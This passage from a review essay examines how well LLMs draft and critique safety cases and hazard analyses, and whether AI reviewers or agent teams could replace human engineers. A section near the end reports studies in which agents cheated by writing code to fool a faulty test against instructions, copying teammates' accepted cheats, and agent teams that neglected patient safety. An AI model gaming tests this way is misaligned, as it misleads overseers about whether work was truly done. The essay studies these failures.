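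If a project keeps several versions of the same requirement, a search can retrieve an old one. Gangopadhyay and colleagues therefore propose attaching a record to every statement a model generates, with its source, the version of that source, the assumptions behind the statement and the reviewer's decision. In their example, a model generates a statement about an infusion pump, which delivers drugs to a patient through a tube. The statement is that a late alarm about a blocked tube could leave the patient with too little of the drug. This assumes that clinical staff rely on the alarm as their main warning. The record would include that assumption, and a person would have to check whether it is true. The proposal is sensible, but they have not yet tested it.

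Standards and sector practice are partly public. A model can learn the text of a standard, or a retrieval program can look it up. It is harder to learn how engineers apply that text, including what they count as a serious injury, how much testing an assessor expects, and which numbers are realistic. Much of this is found only in confidential safety cases and in the habits of people who have written many of them.

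People can lack this knowledge too. The hand-made Baidu Apollo case requires that predicted positions of other road users be within 0.001 metres (one millimetre) of their real positions on average. Published prediction systems are commonly off by tens of centimetres or more, so a specialist would probably have questioned the figure.

Undocumented knowledge concerns how people actually build, use and maintain a system. A technician may know that colleagues tape the X-ray interlock open during maintenance, but nobody is likely to have put that in a report. The Baidu Apollo team had little access to this kind of knowledge. They worked from the public code and published papers, without driving or simulation data, and assumed that the log of erroneous behaviour was empty. Apollo's developers had not reviewed the team's safety case.

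Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, similarly divides safety competence into domain knowledge, standards expertise, operational experience, understanding of context, and judgement. Siddique illustrates context with a robot arm that moves unexpectedly. The risk is low in a supervised factory cell, high in a rehabilitation clinic, and critical in the home of someone with dementia, who may not react to a warning. Siddique argues that retrieval can do little to make up for missing experience, context or judgement, since people develop these by making predictions and seeing what happens. The argument is theoretical, with no experiment to support it, and Siddique leaves open whether an AI system could acquire them in some other way.

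### How LLMs compare with engineers at finding hazards

Hazard analysis depends heavily on domain knowledge, and researchers have tested LLMs on it far more than on safety cases.

People often do the first part of the work, as they do with safety cases. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) automates part of STPA, a method for finding unsafe commands and interactions as well as broken components. Engineers define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them, and draw a diagram of which parts of the system control which others. GPT-4o then analyzes what would happen if the system omitted each control action, performed it wrongly, mistimed it, or stopped it too early or too late. It also generates scenarios that could lead to each unsafe action. Even a system with only five components and 20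 control actions can produce 80 unsafe actions and 320 scenarios. An engineer reviews the list, deletes what doesn't apply and adds whatever is missing.

The most encouraging result comes from a study of a program that plans radiation treatment automatically (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026, *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*). Experts had already analysed the program twice, listing 68 possible failures in one study and 290 in the other. A team of physicists, software developers and quality engineers then asked four LLMs what else could go wrong. The models proposed 190 failures. The team removed 44 as irrelevant or meaningless and 67 as duplicates, which left 79 that the earlier analyses had missed.

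Three of the 79 exceeded the threshold for high risk, and all three involved confusion over who was responsible for what. In the most serious one, staff skip a manual quality check because they assume the software has already done it. A safety analysis should include this problem, which two groups of experts had not described in this form. Still, the team had years of experience with the program and steered the models through many rounds of questions. Nair and colleagues had no comparison group working without LLMs, so some of the 79 may have been found because a third group of experts looked again.

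The same models were poor at rating how much each failure mattered. In this method, the analyst rates severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplies the three numbers. The experts' scores for the 79 failures averaged 36, while the models' averaged 110, mostly because the models rated failures as more severe and harder to detect. Two user groups in South Africa supplied information that the models lacked. They agreed that staff might skip the check, but explained that in their clinics a physicist is responsible for it and an oncologist reviews the plan afterwards.

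When LLMs worked alone, the results were worse. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models the piping diagram of an industrial process. A HAZOP, or hazard and operability study, examines what would happen if something such as flow or pressure departed from its intended value. All four models produced worksheets that scored above 86 percent for similarity to an expert's, but only 19 to 37 percent of the scenarios in them were valid. Studies that score a draft by its resemblance to a reference may therefore overstate its quality. The models also relied heavily on procedures as safeguards, such as instructions to an operator, and suggested few other kinds of protection. They were from the GPT-4o generation, so newer models may well do better.

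### A larger test with newer models

The best recent evidence comes from the car industry. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 records from industrial hazard analyses, all about one malfunction, unrequested drive force. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and first gave each model three solved examples.

Under ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, engineers rate how severe the harm could be (S0 to S3), how often the situation arises (E0 to E4), and how well the driver or others could avoid the harm (C0 to C3, where C3 is the hardest to control). A fixed table converts the ratings into an integrity level, which determines how strict the later safety requirements will be. If none of the ratings is zero, the level depends only on their sum. A total of 7 gives level A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. A lower total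 gets "quality management", which means ordinary care is enough.

One test record describes a car slowing down from 40 kilometres per hour near an intersection while someone crosses 33 metres ahead. The engineers rated it S3, E4 and C1, which total 8 and give level B. A model produced the same first two ratings but gave C3 instead of C1, which led to level D. It apparently failed to account for the car already braking and the driver having room to react.

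Such mistakes were common. GPT-5.5 had the best macro-F1 score for the integrity level, 0.261, and chose the correct level 41.5 percent of the time. Macro-F1 gives every level equal weight, however rare it is, and reaches 1 only if every case is classified correctly. Wu and colleagues also wrote a simple set of rules, such as choosing S3 whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved. In rating the driver's ability to avoid harm, these rules beat 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

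Asking the models to write out their reasoning first often made their ratings worse. Across all nine models, the share of hazards at levels A to C that they wrongly downgraded to quality management rose from 14.9 to 41.0 percent. A modeller who trusted those ratings would leave real hazards with no special safety requirements. In the radiotherapy study the models had rated hazards too high, so a company can't correct the errors by moving every rating up or down.

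Wu and colleagues describe the models as better at writing about hazards than at rating them, but the scores for the writing are mixed. Most of the models were nearly perfect at naming who was at risk, but the best average score for describing the right chain of events in the right setting was 0.200 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models often left out details such as a bend, a slippery surface or poor visibility.

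Some of this may be unfair to the models. In one published example, the engineers' description mentions a downhill road, but neither the model's description nor the scenario printed alongside mentions a slope. If the models were given the same text, the engineers knew something about the situation that wasn't in the record and that the models couldn't have inferred.

The gap between 41.5 percent and the engineers' agreement rate of about 90 percent may also be misleading. The two engineers who checked the records were reviewing ratings that other engineers had already made, and it is easier to agree with an existing answer than to arrive at the same one independently. Wu and colleagues did not ask engineers to rate the scenarios from scratch.

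Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety analysis in the era of large language models*, used ChatGPT to apply STPA to an automatic emergency brake and to a system for managing electricity demand. They found ChatGPT too unreliable without human intervention, but concluded that with careful design it could outperform human experts. Seldon (2025), in *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in the Development of Safety Concepts*, compared LLM output with the work of experienced engineers and saw the models as an aid to expertise, not a replacement for it.

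### Which knowledge is still out of reach

The need for documented facts is no longer a strong reason for a person to write the safety case, because an agent can find those facts if they exist. The agent may still use the wrong version of a document or misread a report, but those errors call for checking, which is separate from writing the case.

Sector practice is harder to judge. The nine models clearly didn't rate risks as the engineers did, but that may reflect a lack of training more than a lasting limit. Wu and colleagues used the dataset's 1,600 training records only as a source of examples for the prompts. A model trained on all of them might learn the engineers' conventions fairly quickly, but it would then learn their mistakes too, and what it learned might not apply to other malfunctions or to another industry.

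Undocumented knowledge is the main obstacle, and a more intelligent model wouldn't remove it. An LLM that has only the project's files can't discover that technicians tape the interlock open, and neither could a brilliant engineer with only those files. But an engineer can also visit the site, watch a shift and notice that people look uncomfortable when asked about maintenance. A company could give a model some of the same access by connecting it to maintenance records and incident reports or by having it interview staff. None of the studies here tried interviews, and staff might be more or less frank with a machine than with a colleague.

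Even then, the knowledge would come from people, though often not from the modeller. The technician knows about the tape, the physicist knows who checks the treatment plan, and Apollo's developers know what their test logs contain. Finding these people and asking them the right questions takes skill, but a modeller who works only from documents will miss much the same things as the agent.

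## Can a machine judge whether a safety argument holds?

Suppose an agent has found every relevant document about the X-ray scanner, and an engineer has learned from the technicians that they tape the interlock open. Someone still has to decide whether the argument is good enough. Sivakumar and colleagues called this critical thinking and cited it as a reason to keep the modeller, but didn't test it. Other researchers have since tested parts of it, mostly by asking LLMs to raise objections to existing safety cases or to review them.

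### What the judgement involves

A reviewer with good critical judgement notices when evidence doesn't bear on a claim, when an assumption doesn't hold in practice, and when a hazard is missing. A missing hazard is the hardest to notice because the diagram has no box for the reviewer to question.

The reviewer also has to recognise when a true objection doesn't matter. Perhaps nobody tested the scanner below minus 20 degrees. That is a real gap in the tests, but the scanner stands in a heated terminal, and a team that spends a week on cold-weather testing has a week less for the interlock.

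Dismissing objections takes up much of the work of assessing a safety argument. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the Assurance 2.0 framework to AI, an unresolved objection, or "defeater", leaves the claim it affects unsupported, along with every claim above it. The team must refute the defeater, change the argument or change the system, although it can accept some doubts as residual. Each objection an LLM produces therefore adds a decision for the team.

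Each dismissal needs a reason that a later reader can check. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers and concludes that engineers document defeaters inconsistently. It proposes a standard card that records who raised the objection, where it applies, why the team accepted or dismissed it, and what risk remains. The researchers have tried the card on two example systems but have not yet run a user study.

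### Why checking the form is not enough

Safety arguments are defeasible, meaning that new information can overturn the conclusion even if the evidence hasn't changed. *CoDefeater* (Gohar, Lutz and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a claim that a small drone has enough charge to complete its mission. A reading from the battery monitor supports the claim, but the same reading no longer supports it once someone discovers that the monitor is out of calibration. In mathematics, by contrast, no later discovery about the world can make a correctly proved theorem false.

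The calibration fault is an undermining defeater, which gives a reason to distrust the evidence. *Examining the Effectiveness of Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Identification of Defeaters* (Khakzad Shahandashti, 2024) lists this type alongside the rebutting and undercutting defeaters that SCSC describes. A program that checks only an argument's form would find nothing wrong with the drone's case, because the claim is linked to evidence in the right place.

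Programs can learn a good deal about the form of a safety argument. Ikhwantri and Marijan trained graph neural networks, which learn from data made up of linked items, on published assurance cases. When shown one real link and one false one, the networks ranked the real link higher about 76 percent of the time. They were also good at telling human-written cases from LLM-written ones, with an F1 score of about 0.94 out of 1. Ikhwantri and Marijan stress that they use the networks to study structure, not to assess quality.

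### Asking an LLM for objections

The CoDefeater study was an early test of whether an LLM can find defeaters. Gohar, Lutz and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, now several generations old, on two assurance cases with a total of 67 claims and 123 known defeaters. One case was for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, from its own beams. The other was for a drone battery.

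The researchers told GPT-3.5 to act as an expert safety analyst, then gave it one claim at a time with no other information about the system. Two of the researchers compared its answers with the known defeaters. GPT-3.5 fully matched more than half of them, partly matched more than a third, and missed 17, or about 14 percent.

GPT-3.5 struggled with defeaters that questioned an assumption hidden in the claim. For example, one claim about the collider depends on detecting the loss of a 10-megahertz signal. The analysts had asked whether that was the right signal to monitor, since a similar signal from elsewhere could make the system appear ready when it wasn't. GPT-3.5 didn't question the choice of signal. Someone reviewing the X-ray case would make the same mistake by accepting C1, which states that the team has identified all causes.

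GPT-3.5 also proposed five reasonable defeaters for the drone that weren't on the researchers' list. In one, the drone uses up its battery dodging interference, such as birds, which do attack drones. Some of its other suggestions were far-fetched, like budget constraints.

The match rate probably overstates how well GPT-3.5 did. It measures how many known defeaters the model found, with no penalty for useless suggestions, so a long list of general worries would score well. The known defeaters also came from people, so any problem that both the analysts and GPT-3.5 overlooked doesn't appear in the results.

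Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024) looked at usefulness more directly. They had GPT-4 generate 171 defeaters for the collider case and for a car's adaptive cruise control, and the developers of the two cases confirmed 25 percent of them as reasonable doubts or errors in the argument. That is a respectable result for a search that takes minutes, particularly since the people who wrote an argument may be slow to admit its faults. But a team using the tool would also have had to read and reject about 128 other objections.

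In a later talk about the project, *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, Viger (2025) reported that about 52 percent of the defeaters were concrete about what was wrong, where and why, and only about 5 percent were beyond repair. Comparing these figures with the developers' answers shows that at least a quarter of all the defeaters were fully concrete but still not confirmed, so an objection can be clear and specific without being right or important.

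The project also had eight practitioners use the tool on assurance cases. They added about 32 percent of the generated defeaters to their cases and found the tool especially useful as a check after their own first pass. About 23 percent of the defeaters came only from people and about 30 percent only from the LLM, which is good evidence for using both.

Viger argues that the risk is low because an LLM that invents a defeater creates false doubt, not false confidence. That is true of a single objection, but a team that has to deal with a hundred weak objections over a whole project may give too little attention to the one that matters.

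### Experts disagree about which objections are good

Researchers need some agreement on what makes an objection good before they can judge whether LLMs raise good ones. In Viger's project, expert reviewers rated the "what", "where" and "why" of each objection, or defeater, as 0 (absent), 1 (generic) or 2 (specific and reasonable). One defeater was that the cruise control's radar and machine learning might not keep a safe distance. It scored 1 for "what" because it was vague, 0 for "where" because it didn't name a claim, and 2 for "why" because the reason was clear.

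Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, calculated how often two of these reviewers agreed, using Cohen's kappa. This measure corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. For the "why" of the cruise-control defeaters, the reviewers gave the same rating in 42 of 75 cases (56%). Both gave the top rating most of the time, so they would have agreed in about 57% of cases by chance, which makes kappa about −0.02. Across the three parts and two systems, kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.44.

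Kappa can be low despite frequent agreement when most ratings are the same, so the −0.02 makes the reviewers' 56 percent agreement look worse than it is. Even so, they disagreed on 33 of 75 short texts, and they were only rating how specific and reasonable each part was, which is easier than judging whether an objection should stop a system from going into use.

Rohlinger and colleagues see this disagreement as a reason to automate the scoring. They trained classifiers mainly on defeaters the reviewers agreed about and tested them on defeaters the reviewers disagreed about. They report an average F1 of 0.84, but this figure seems to count a prediction as correct if it matches either reviewer. Measured against one reviewer at a time, the same program scored between 0.43 and 0.69.

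The published counts may explain why the first figure is so high. In the cruise-control test set of 42 defeaters, the reviewers rated every "why" either 1 or 2 and disagreed on about 31. Both gave a 1 to only about two, so a program that gave everything a 2, the top rating, would have matched at least one reviewer on about 40 of the 42. The trained program gave the top rating 40 times.

So the program hasn't resolved the experts' disagreement and would be little help in choosing between objections. A better classifier would have the same problem, because nobody has established which reviewer was right. The answer often depends on facts about the system that are in neither the defeater nor the ratings.

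### LLMs as reviewers

Yu and colleagues gave LLMs a broader task, reviewing whole assurance cases written by people. They used the four steps of SCSC's review process, from understanding the argument to trying to defeat it, as separate criteria. Four models reviewed four cases against each criterion, with three prompt styles and five runs of each combination, producing 960 reviews.

The models scored the cases from 1 (correct) to 5 (totally flawed). Although their averages were mostly close to 3, their individual scores agreed no more than chance would predict. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. A company that relied on one model's score could have got a different answer by choosing another model.

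One of the researchers then rated all 960 reviews, again with 1 as the best score. The table gives the averages for the prompts that included step-by-step instructions and a worked example.

| Model | Detail when trying to defeat the argument | Usefulness when trying to defeat the argument | Usefulness when checking structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.2 | 3.15 | 2.35 |
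| GPT-4o | 1.3 | 3.35 | 2.55 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.2 | 3.55 | 3.5 |

All four models explained their objections in detail, but the researcher found the objections moderately useful at best. In a typical example, DeepSeek-R1 warned that the operational testing logs in the Baidu Apollo case might not support two goals unless the logs covered both design and operation. This is true, but a reviewer could say much the same about almost any test log.

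The models were more useful for checking structure, though they weren't reliable there either. The case for a drug pump uses the label G3 for two goals, an unsupported one about giving the patient too much of the drug and a supported one about giving too little. DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported the unsupported goal, but Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that both lacked evidence. Across the runs, the models consistently found at least half of the duplicate labels, while an ordinary program could find all of them by comparing the labels.

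Some of the useless objections were partly due to missing information. They were often about outside documents that the case referred to but that Yu and colleagues didn't have and so couldn't give the models. Retrieving those documents might prevent such objections. It probably wouldn't help the models identify the unsupported goals they missed, since the text they received already showed which goals had nothing beneath them.

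Yu and colleagues want human reviewers to correct and complete the models' reviews, which is sensible given these errors. But their study can't show how good the models are compared with people, because no human assessor reviewed the same cases. There was also no agreed list of faults to find, so nobody knows how many serious problems the models missed. The ratings also depend largely on one person's opinion. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones would probably make fewer of the simple mistakes.

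### Translating claims into logic

A program can check an argument's logic only after someone has translated the claims into formulas. Bloomfield, co-author of Assurance 2.0, tested this step on 285 anonymised claims from real safety cases and described the test in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (2025). Gemini Pro turned each claim into a subject, a verb and an object, then turned the result back into ordinary English. Bloomfield compared the new sentences with the originals.

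The two matched directly in 101 cases, and in another 148 the wording changed but the meaning did not. In the remaining 36, about 13 percent, the translation lost or changed some of the meaning. At that rate, about two of the 15 goals in the Baidu Apollo case would be mistranslated.

Most of the damage was to qualifications. "Socio-technical-financial-political complexities" became "complexities", and a clause explaining that something was necessary for safe operation disappeared. Safety engineers add such phrases to limit a claim. If "the interlock works on new machines" loses its last three words, a logic program will apply the claim to old machines too.

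Translating back into English doesn't catch every error. One entry, "Threat assessment by system architecture", had no verb. Gemini has to supply one, and Bloomfield points out that it could choose "is adequate" where the author meant "is performed". The English version would then repeat "is adequate", so the two translations would agree. Because a team can perform a very poor threat assessment, the choice of verb could determine whether the argument holds.

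Bloomfield also sees a possible benefit in claims that are hard to translate, because the difficulty may show the modeller that a claim is too vague or too complicated and needs another look. For now, though, a person has to check that the formulas mean what the claims mean before anyone can put much trust in the logic program's result.

### Estimating how many objections nobody has found

In another trial, Bloomfield asked ChatGPT and Gemini Pro for defeaters to the HARDENS report, which describes a demonstration of a digital safety system for nuclear reactors. The lists overlapped a good deal. Both included doubts about whether the requirements were complete, the verification tools were sound, and the links between documents were correct. Gemini's list also included doubts about the logic of the assurance case itself, while ChatGPT's included the possibility that the tools would give people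 false confidence.

Neither model found the defeater that Bloomfield considered most important, though they found the class it belongs to. In the X-ray case, the class would be "operators may misuse the equipment", and the defeater would be "technicians tape the interlock open". Knowing the class is useful because a good engineer might then find the specific defeater by visiting the site. But a team could also answer the general objection by citing the training manual, and never learn about the tape.

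Bloomfield then tried to estimate how many defeaters both models had missed. The method, capture-recapture, comes from counting fish. A biologist catches some fish, tags them and puts them back. If a quarter of the next catch has tags, the first catch was probably about a quarter of the fish in the lake.

With two lists of defeaters, the estimate is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers on each list, m is the number on both, and N is the estimated total. Suppose one model finds 30 defeaters and the other finds 28, with 12 in common. The second model found 12 of the first model's 30, or 40 percent. If it also found 40 percent of all the defeaters that exist, its 28 imply a total of 28 / 0.4 = 70. The two models have found 46 different ones, so about 24 remain.

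The calculation assumes that the second model is no more likely to find a defeater if the first one did. Bloomfield doubts this, since the models have learned from much of the same material. Suppose there are 70 defeaters, but 30 of them depend on things that neither model knows, such as what happens during maintenance. The models can find only the other 40. If they still find 30 and 28, they will have about 21 in common, because 30 × 28 / 40 = 21. The formula then gives 30 × 28 / 21 = 40. The models have found 37 different defeaters, so the team thinks about three are left, when there are actually 33.

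Shared blind spots therefore raise m and make the estimate too low, which is more dangerous than making it too high. Someone also has to decide which objections count as the same. One of ChatGPT's objections was that over-abstraction might hide defects, and one of Gemini's was that a particular model of the system left out timing and hardware failures. If the team counts such pairs as matches and m rises from 12 to 16, the estimate falls from 70 to about 53.

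Bloomfield's own figures were about 70 defeaters overall and about 30 important ones, and he calls the exercise speculation. The method might still be useful as a warning, because if two lists barely overlap, many defeaters probably remain unfound. A large overlap is much weaker evidence that the search is nearly complete.

### Do AI reviewers make the same mistakes?

The same problem arises if a company wants to replace its human reviewer with a second AI. Adding a second reviewer helps only to the extent that the two make different mistakes.

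Different LLMs make similar mistakes more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that mistakes are more similar between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. A company therefore can't assume that newer models will make less similar mistakes, even if they make fewer of them.

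Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how strongly errors were correlated across a panel of ten LLM judges. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones. They calculated that the ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. A standard formula for correlated measurements, 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), gives the same answer. By this formula, a hundred such judges would provide less information than five independent ones.

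Using a different type of AI may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares LLMs with specialised models for grading written work and reports that the LLMs repeated nearly all of one specialised model's confident errors.

None of these studies used safety cases, where the correlation could be higher or lower. The disagreement between Yu and colleagues' four models does not show that the models are independent, because two models can give a case different scores and still miss the same missing hazard. All four models missed some of the unsupported goals.

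Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find out which mistakes the judges share. For safety cases, experts would have to agree on the faults in each example. Building such a set would take a lot of work, because real cases are often confidential and the reviewers in Viger's project couldn't agree on much simpler questions.

Human reviewers share blind spots too. Khakzad Shahandashti cites the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. Investigators found that all the organisations and people involved in its safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway". An assessor with the same training and documents as the modeller may add little, so the better reason to include a person is their access to undocumented knowledge.

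### Reviewers in teams of AI agents

Two studies from November 2026 tested what happens when AI agents review one another's work. The agents in both studies wrote software, but a company that automated its safety cases would probably organise its agents in a similar way.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, each made up of a manager and eight programmers. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

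The teams gave safety less weight than the single agent did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught by the teams' programs was about 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 1 and 5 points for two less capable models.

Adding reviewers didn't reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each programmer a reviewer, having the programmers review one another, and having the manager review everything. They then repeated all three arrangements with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system, but the gap remained.

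The teams seem to have done worse largely because nobody took responsibility for the whole task. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, less likely to notice that it was missing patients, and less likely to fix the problem if they did notice. In a statistical analysis of all five models, accounting for these three behaviours reduced the single agent's advantage from 24 points to about 4. The explanation fitted less well on a second task, recommending news articles.

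The X-ray case could easily go wrong in the same way. One agent reviews the software branch and another the interlock branch. Both branches are sound, so both agents approve, but neither checks whether the argument needs a third branch.

The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. This usually brought the teams back to about the level of a single agent. The agent in charge was an AI, so the study doesn't show that only a person can fill that role. It suggests that a company should assign the role explicitly instead of adding reviewers. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, and they compared the teams with a single agent's choice, which may itself not be safe enough.

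In the other study, agents cheated even though an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. Agents could honestly fail the test or report it, or they could cheat by writing code to fool it, which the instructions forbade. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat in the shared record, where it nearly always had a label saying the reviewer had rejected it.

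Seeing a cheat accepted made agents much more likely to cheat. In the main team experiment, 94 percent of the agents who saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Warnings from honest teammates greatly reduced cheating if no cheat had yet been accepted. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced that to 12, and two reduced it to 2. The results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

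In a safety case, the equivalent of a cheat might be a claim that cites a certificate nobody has. Other agents might copy the idea if an AI reviewer rejects the claim but leaves it in the project's shared files, or treat it as approved practice if the reviewer accepts it. This is a guess, because Vaid tested only programming tasks, but a cautious company could keep rejected arguments where its drafting agents can't see them.

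Vaid's reviewer also shows where a second AI could replace a person. It had a clear rule to apply, and the evidence of a violation was in the code. Some checks on a safety case are similar, such as whether a cited document exists or a test report covers the current software version. Checking whether the list of causes is complete is different, because the answer may not be in anything the reviewer can read. If two models approve that list, the company has learned that neither found another cause, and it should count that as rather less than two independent reviews.

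## What is the case for automating the whole task?

Keeping a person in the process makes sense only if that person catches things the software misses, and supporters of automation can argue that people overestimate how well they do this work. Engineers write flawed safety cases and take months or years to finish them, while AI has begun to draft nuclear safety documents in about a day. Supporters can also point out that most of the experiments with discouraging results used models that few people would choose now.

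### Mistakes in safety cases that people wrote

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues checked three published safety cases for faulty reasoning. Two of them read each case independently and marked every step they thought was unsound, then agreed on a final list.

| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Marked by both | Final list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
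| Flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Burying radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing European airspace as a whole | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

The most common fault in the first case was evidence that didn't support the claim above it. Four statements were supposed to show that the design of the flight crews' training was valid, but three of them were only claims that parts of the training had a specification, and a course can have a complete specification and still teach the wrong thing.

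In the whole-airspace case, one argument went region by region and concluded that the entire airspace was safe. It omitted what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to a colleague in the next region. Dividing the U-SHIFT vehicle into subsystems creates the same risk, so the weakness isn't specific to LLMs.

The reviewers also differed a good deal. In the first case, they agreed on only 4 of the 29 faults. This is partly because one poor inference appears about fifteen times, and reviewer A stopped marking it after the first few while reviewer B marked every instance. But agreement is no better if that inference is counted once, because it is the only one of about fifteen separate faults that both reviewers noticed.

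For the whole-airspace case, the formula Bloomfield borrowed from fish counting gives an estimate of 20 faults (10 × 8 / 4), six more than the pair found. The expert reviewers in Viger's project also often disagreed, so a company can't treat one assessor's approval as a precise measurement.

Still, these numbers don't show that people are bad at safety. Two of the three cases were preliminary, and the reviewers chose cases they could follow without specialist knowledge. They judged the form of the arguments, not whether the systems were safe, so an air traffic specialist might have dismissed some faults as harmless or found worse ones. The reviewers found only two faults in the 22 pages of the Swiss case, which suggests that people can write safety cases well.

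Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a more basic criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Engineers who set out to show that a system is safe will notice evidence that it is and interpret unclear evidence as further support. The Nimrod's safety case is a well-known example. Leveson's remedy was to have engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe, as they do in a good hazard analysis.

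An LLM given the same assignment will probably do the same thing. When the Toronto team asked GPT-4 to argue for the X-ray scanner, it supplied certificates and training records that nobody had mentioned. But a team can ask a fresh copy of the model to attack the finished argument. That copy has an advantage over the modeller because it hasn't spent six months on the project and has no manager waiting for approval. This fits the experience of the practitioners in Viger's project, who found generated objections useful after their own first pass.

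This is an argument for adding a machine, though. To justify removing the people, a company would need to know that machine-made safety cases contain fewer serious faults than human ones. Nobody appears to have tested this by giving engineers and a current model the same project files and having reviewers count the faults without knowing who wrote what. *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, by Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, proposes software as an assistant for finding such faults, because manual review takes a lot of labour and expensive expertise. Tim Kelly, whose six-step method SCSC teaches, co-wrote the paper.

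### Length, cost and delay

*Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) reports that British nuclear safety cases have become longer, more complex and more technical. Economist John Fingleton led the review's taskforce, which the Prime Minister set up to find ways of completing nuclear projects faster without making them less safe. The taskforce found that safety cases consume huge resources within companies and are hard for regulators to review. It warned that people can't "see the wood for the trees" with so much technical detail.

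The paperwork for a single project, including environmental assessments and planning applications, often runs to tens of thousands of pages. Companies and some regulators hire consultants to deal with it, and the consultants have little incentive to keep it short. The taskforce also expects a critical shortage of safety-case experts, in an industry that has to recruit and train about 40,000 people over five years.

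Fingleton doesn't list slow writing among the main causes, so this is a weaker reason to automate than it looks. Companies overcomplicate their solutions to avoid a challenge from the regulator, aim to get a safety case right first time, and rarely contest demands they think excessive. In the defence sector, several layers of reviewers re-examine the same technical detail. A faster drafting tool would change none of this, and it could make safety cases longer, since an extra hundred pages would take almost no effort to write.

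One of the taskforce's examples has little to do with writing. At Winfrith, an old nuclear site in England, a contractor had been removing asbestos from a closed reactor for four years under an approved plan. Then a change of regulators led to the plan being withdrawn, and the site's operator had to obtain a second asbestos licence, although the contractor already had one. The work itself didn't change, but the delay lasted 12 months and cost about £8.5 million.

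The taskforce proposes shortening safety cases and turning them back into documents that help the operator run the plant. It welcomes AI, but as a tool "in the hands of the UK's subject matter experts". The UK government has accepted all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations in principle. Much of the evidence comes from consultations and workshops, and the report doesn't cite individual responses because the taskforce wanted people to speak openly, so outsiders can't easily check how much longer safety cases have become, or why.

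*AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026), a set of slides from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, makes a bolder proposal. It suggests using AI agents as intermediaries between applicants and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the American regulator, to resolve interactions that involve no issue that could block the application. These made up 95 percent of the interactions in an analysis of more than 1,200 documents from advanced reactor applications. According to the slides, licensing NuScale's small reactor around 2020 cost $500 million and took seven years. The goal is $10 million and a year and a half. The slides also give a "current result" of $28 million and 15 months, which appears to be a projection.

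This is probably the best argument for automating most of the work, because it implies that experts spend much of their time on exchanges that need little expertise. But it is hard to tell which exchanges belong to the other 5 percent. Suppose a regulator asks the maker of the X-ray scanner how often technicians service the interlock. The question is routine until someone mentions the tape. An agent that replied from the maintenance manual would answer correctly according to the documents, but nobody would learn about the tape.

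### AI drafts of nuclear safety documents

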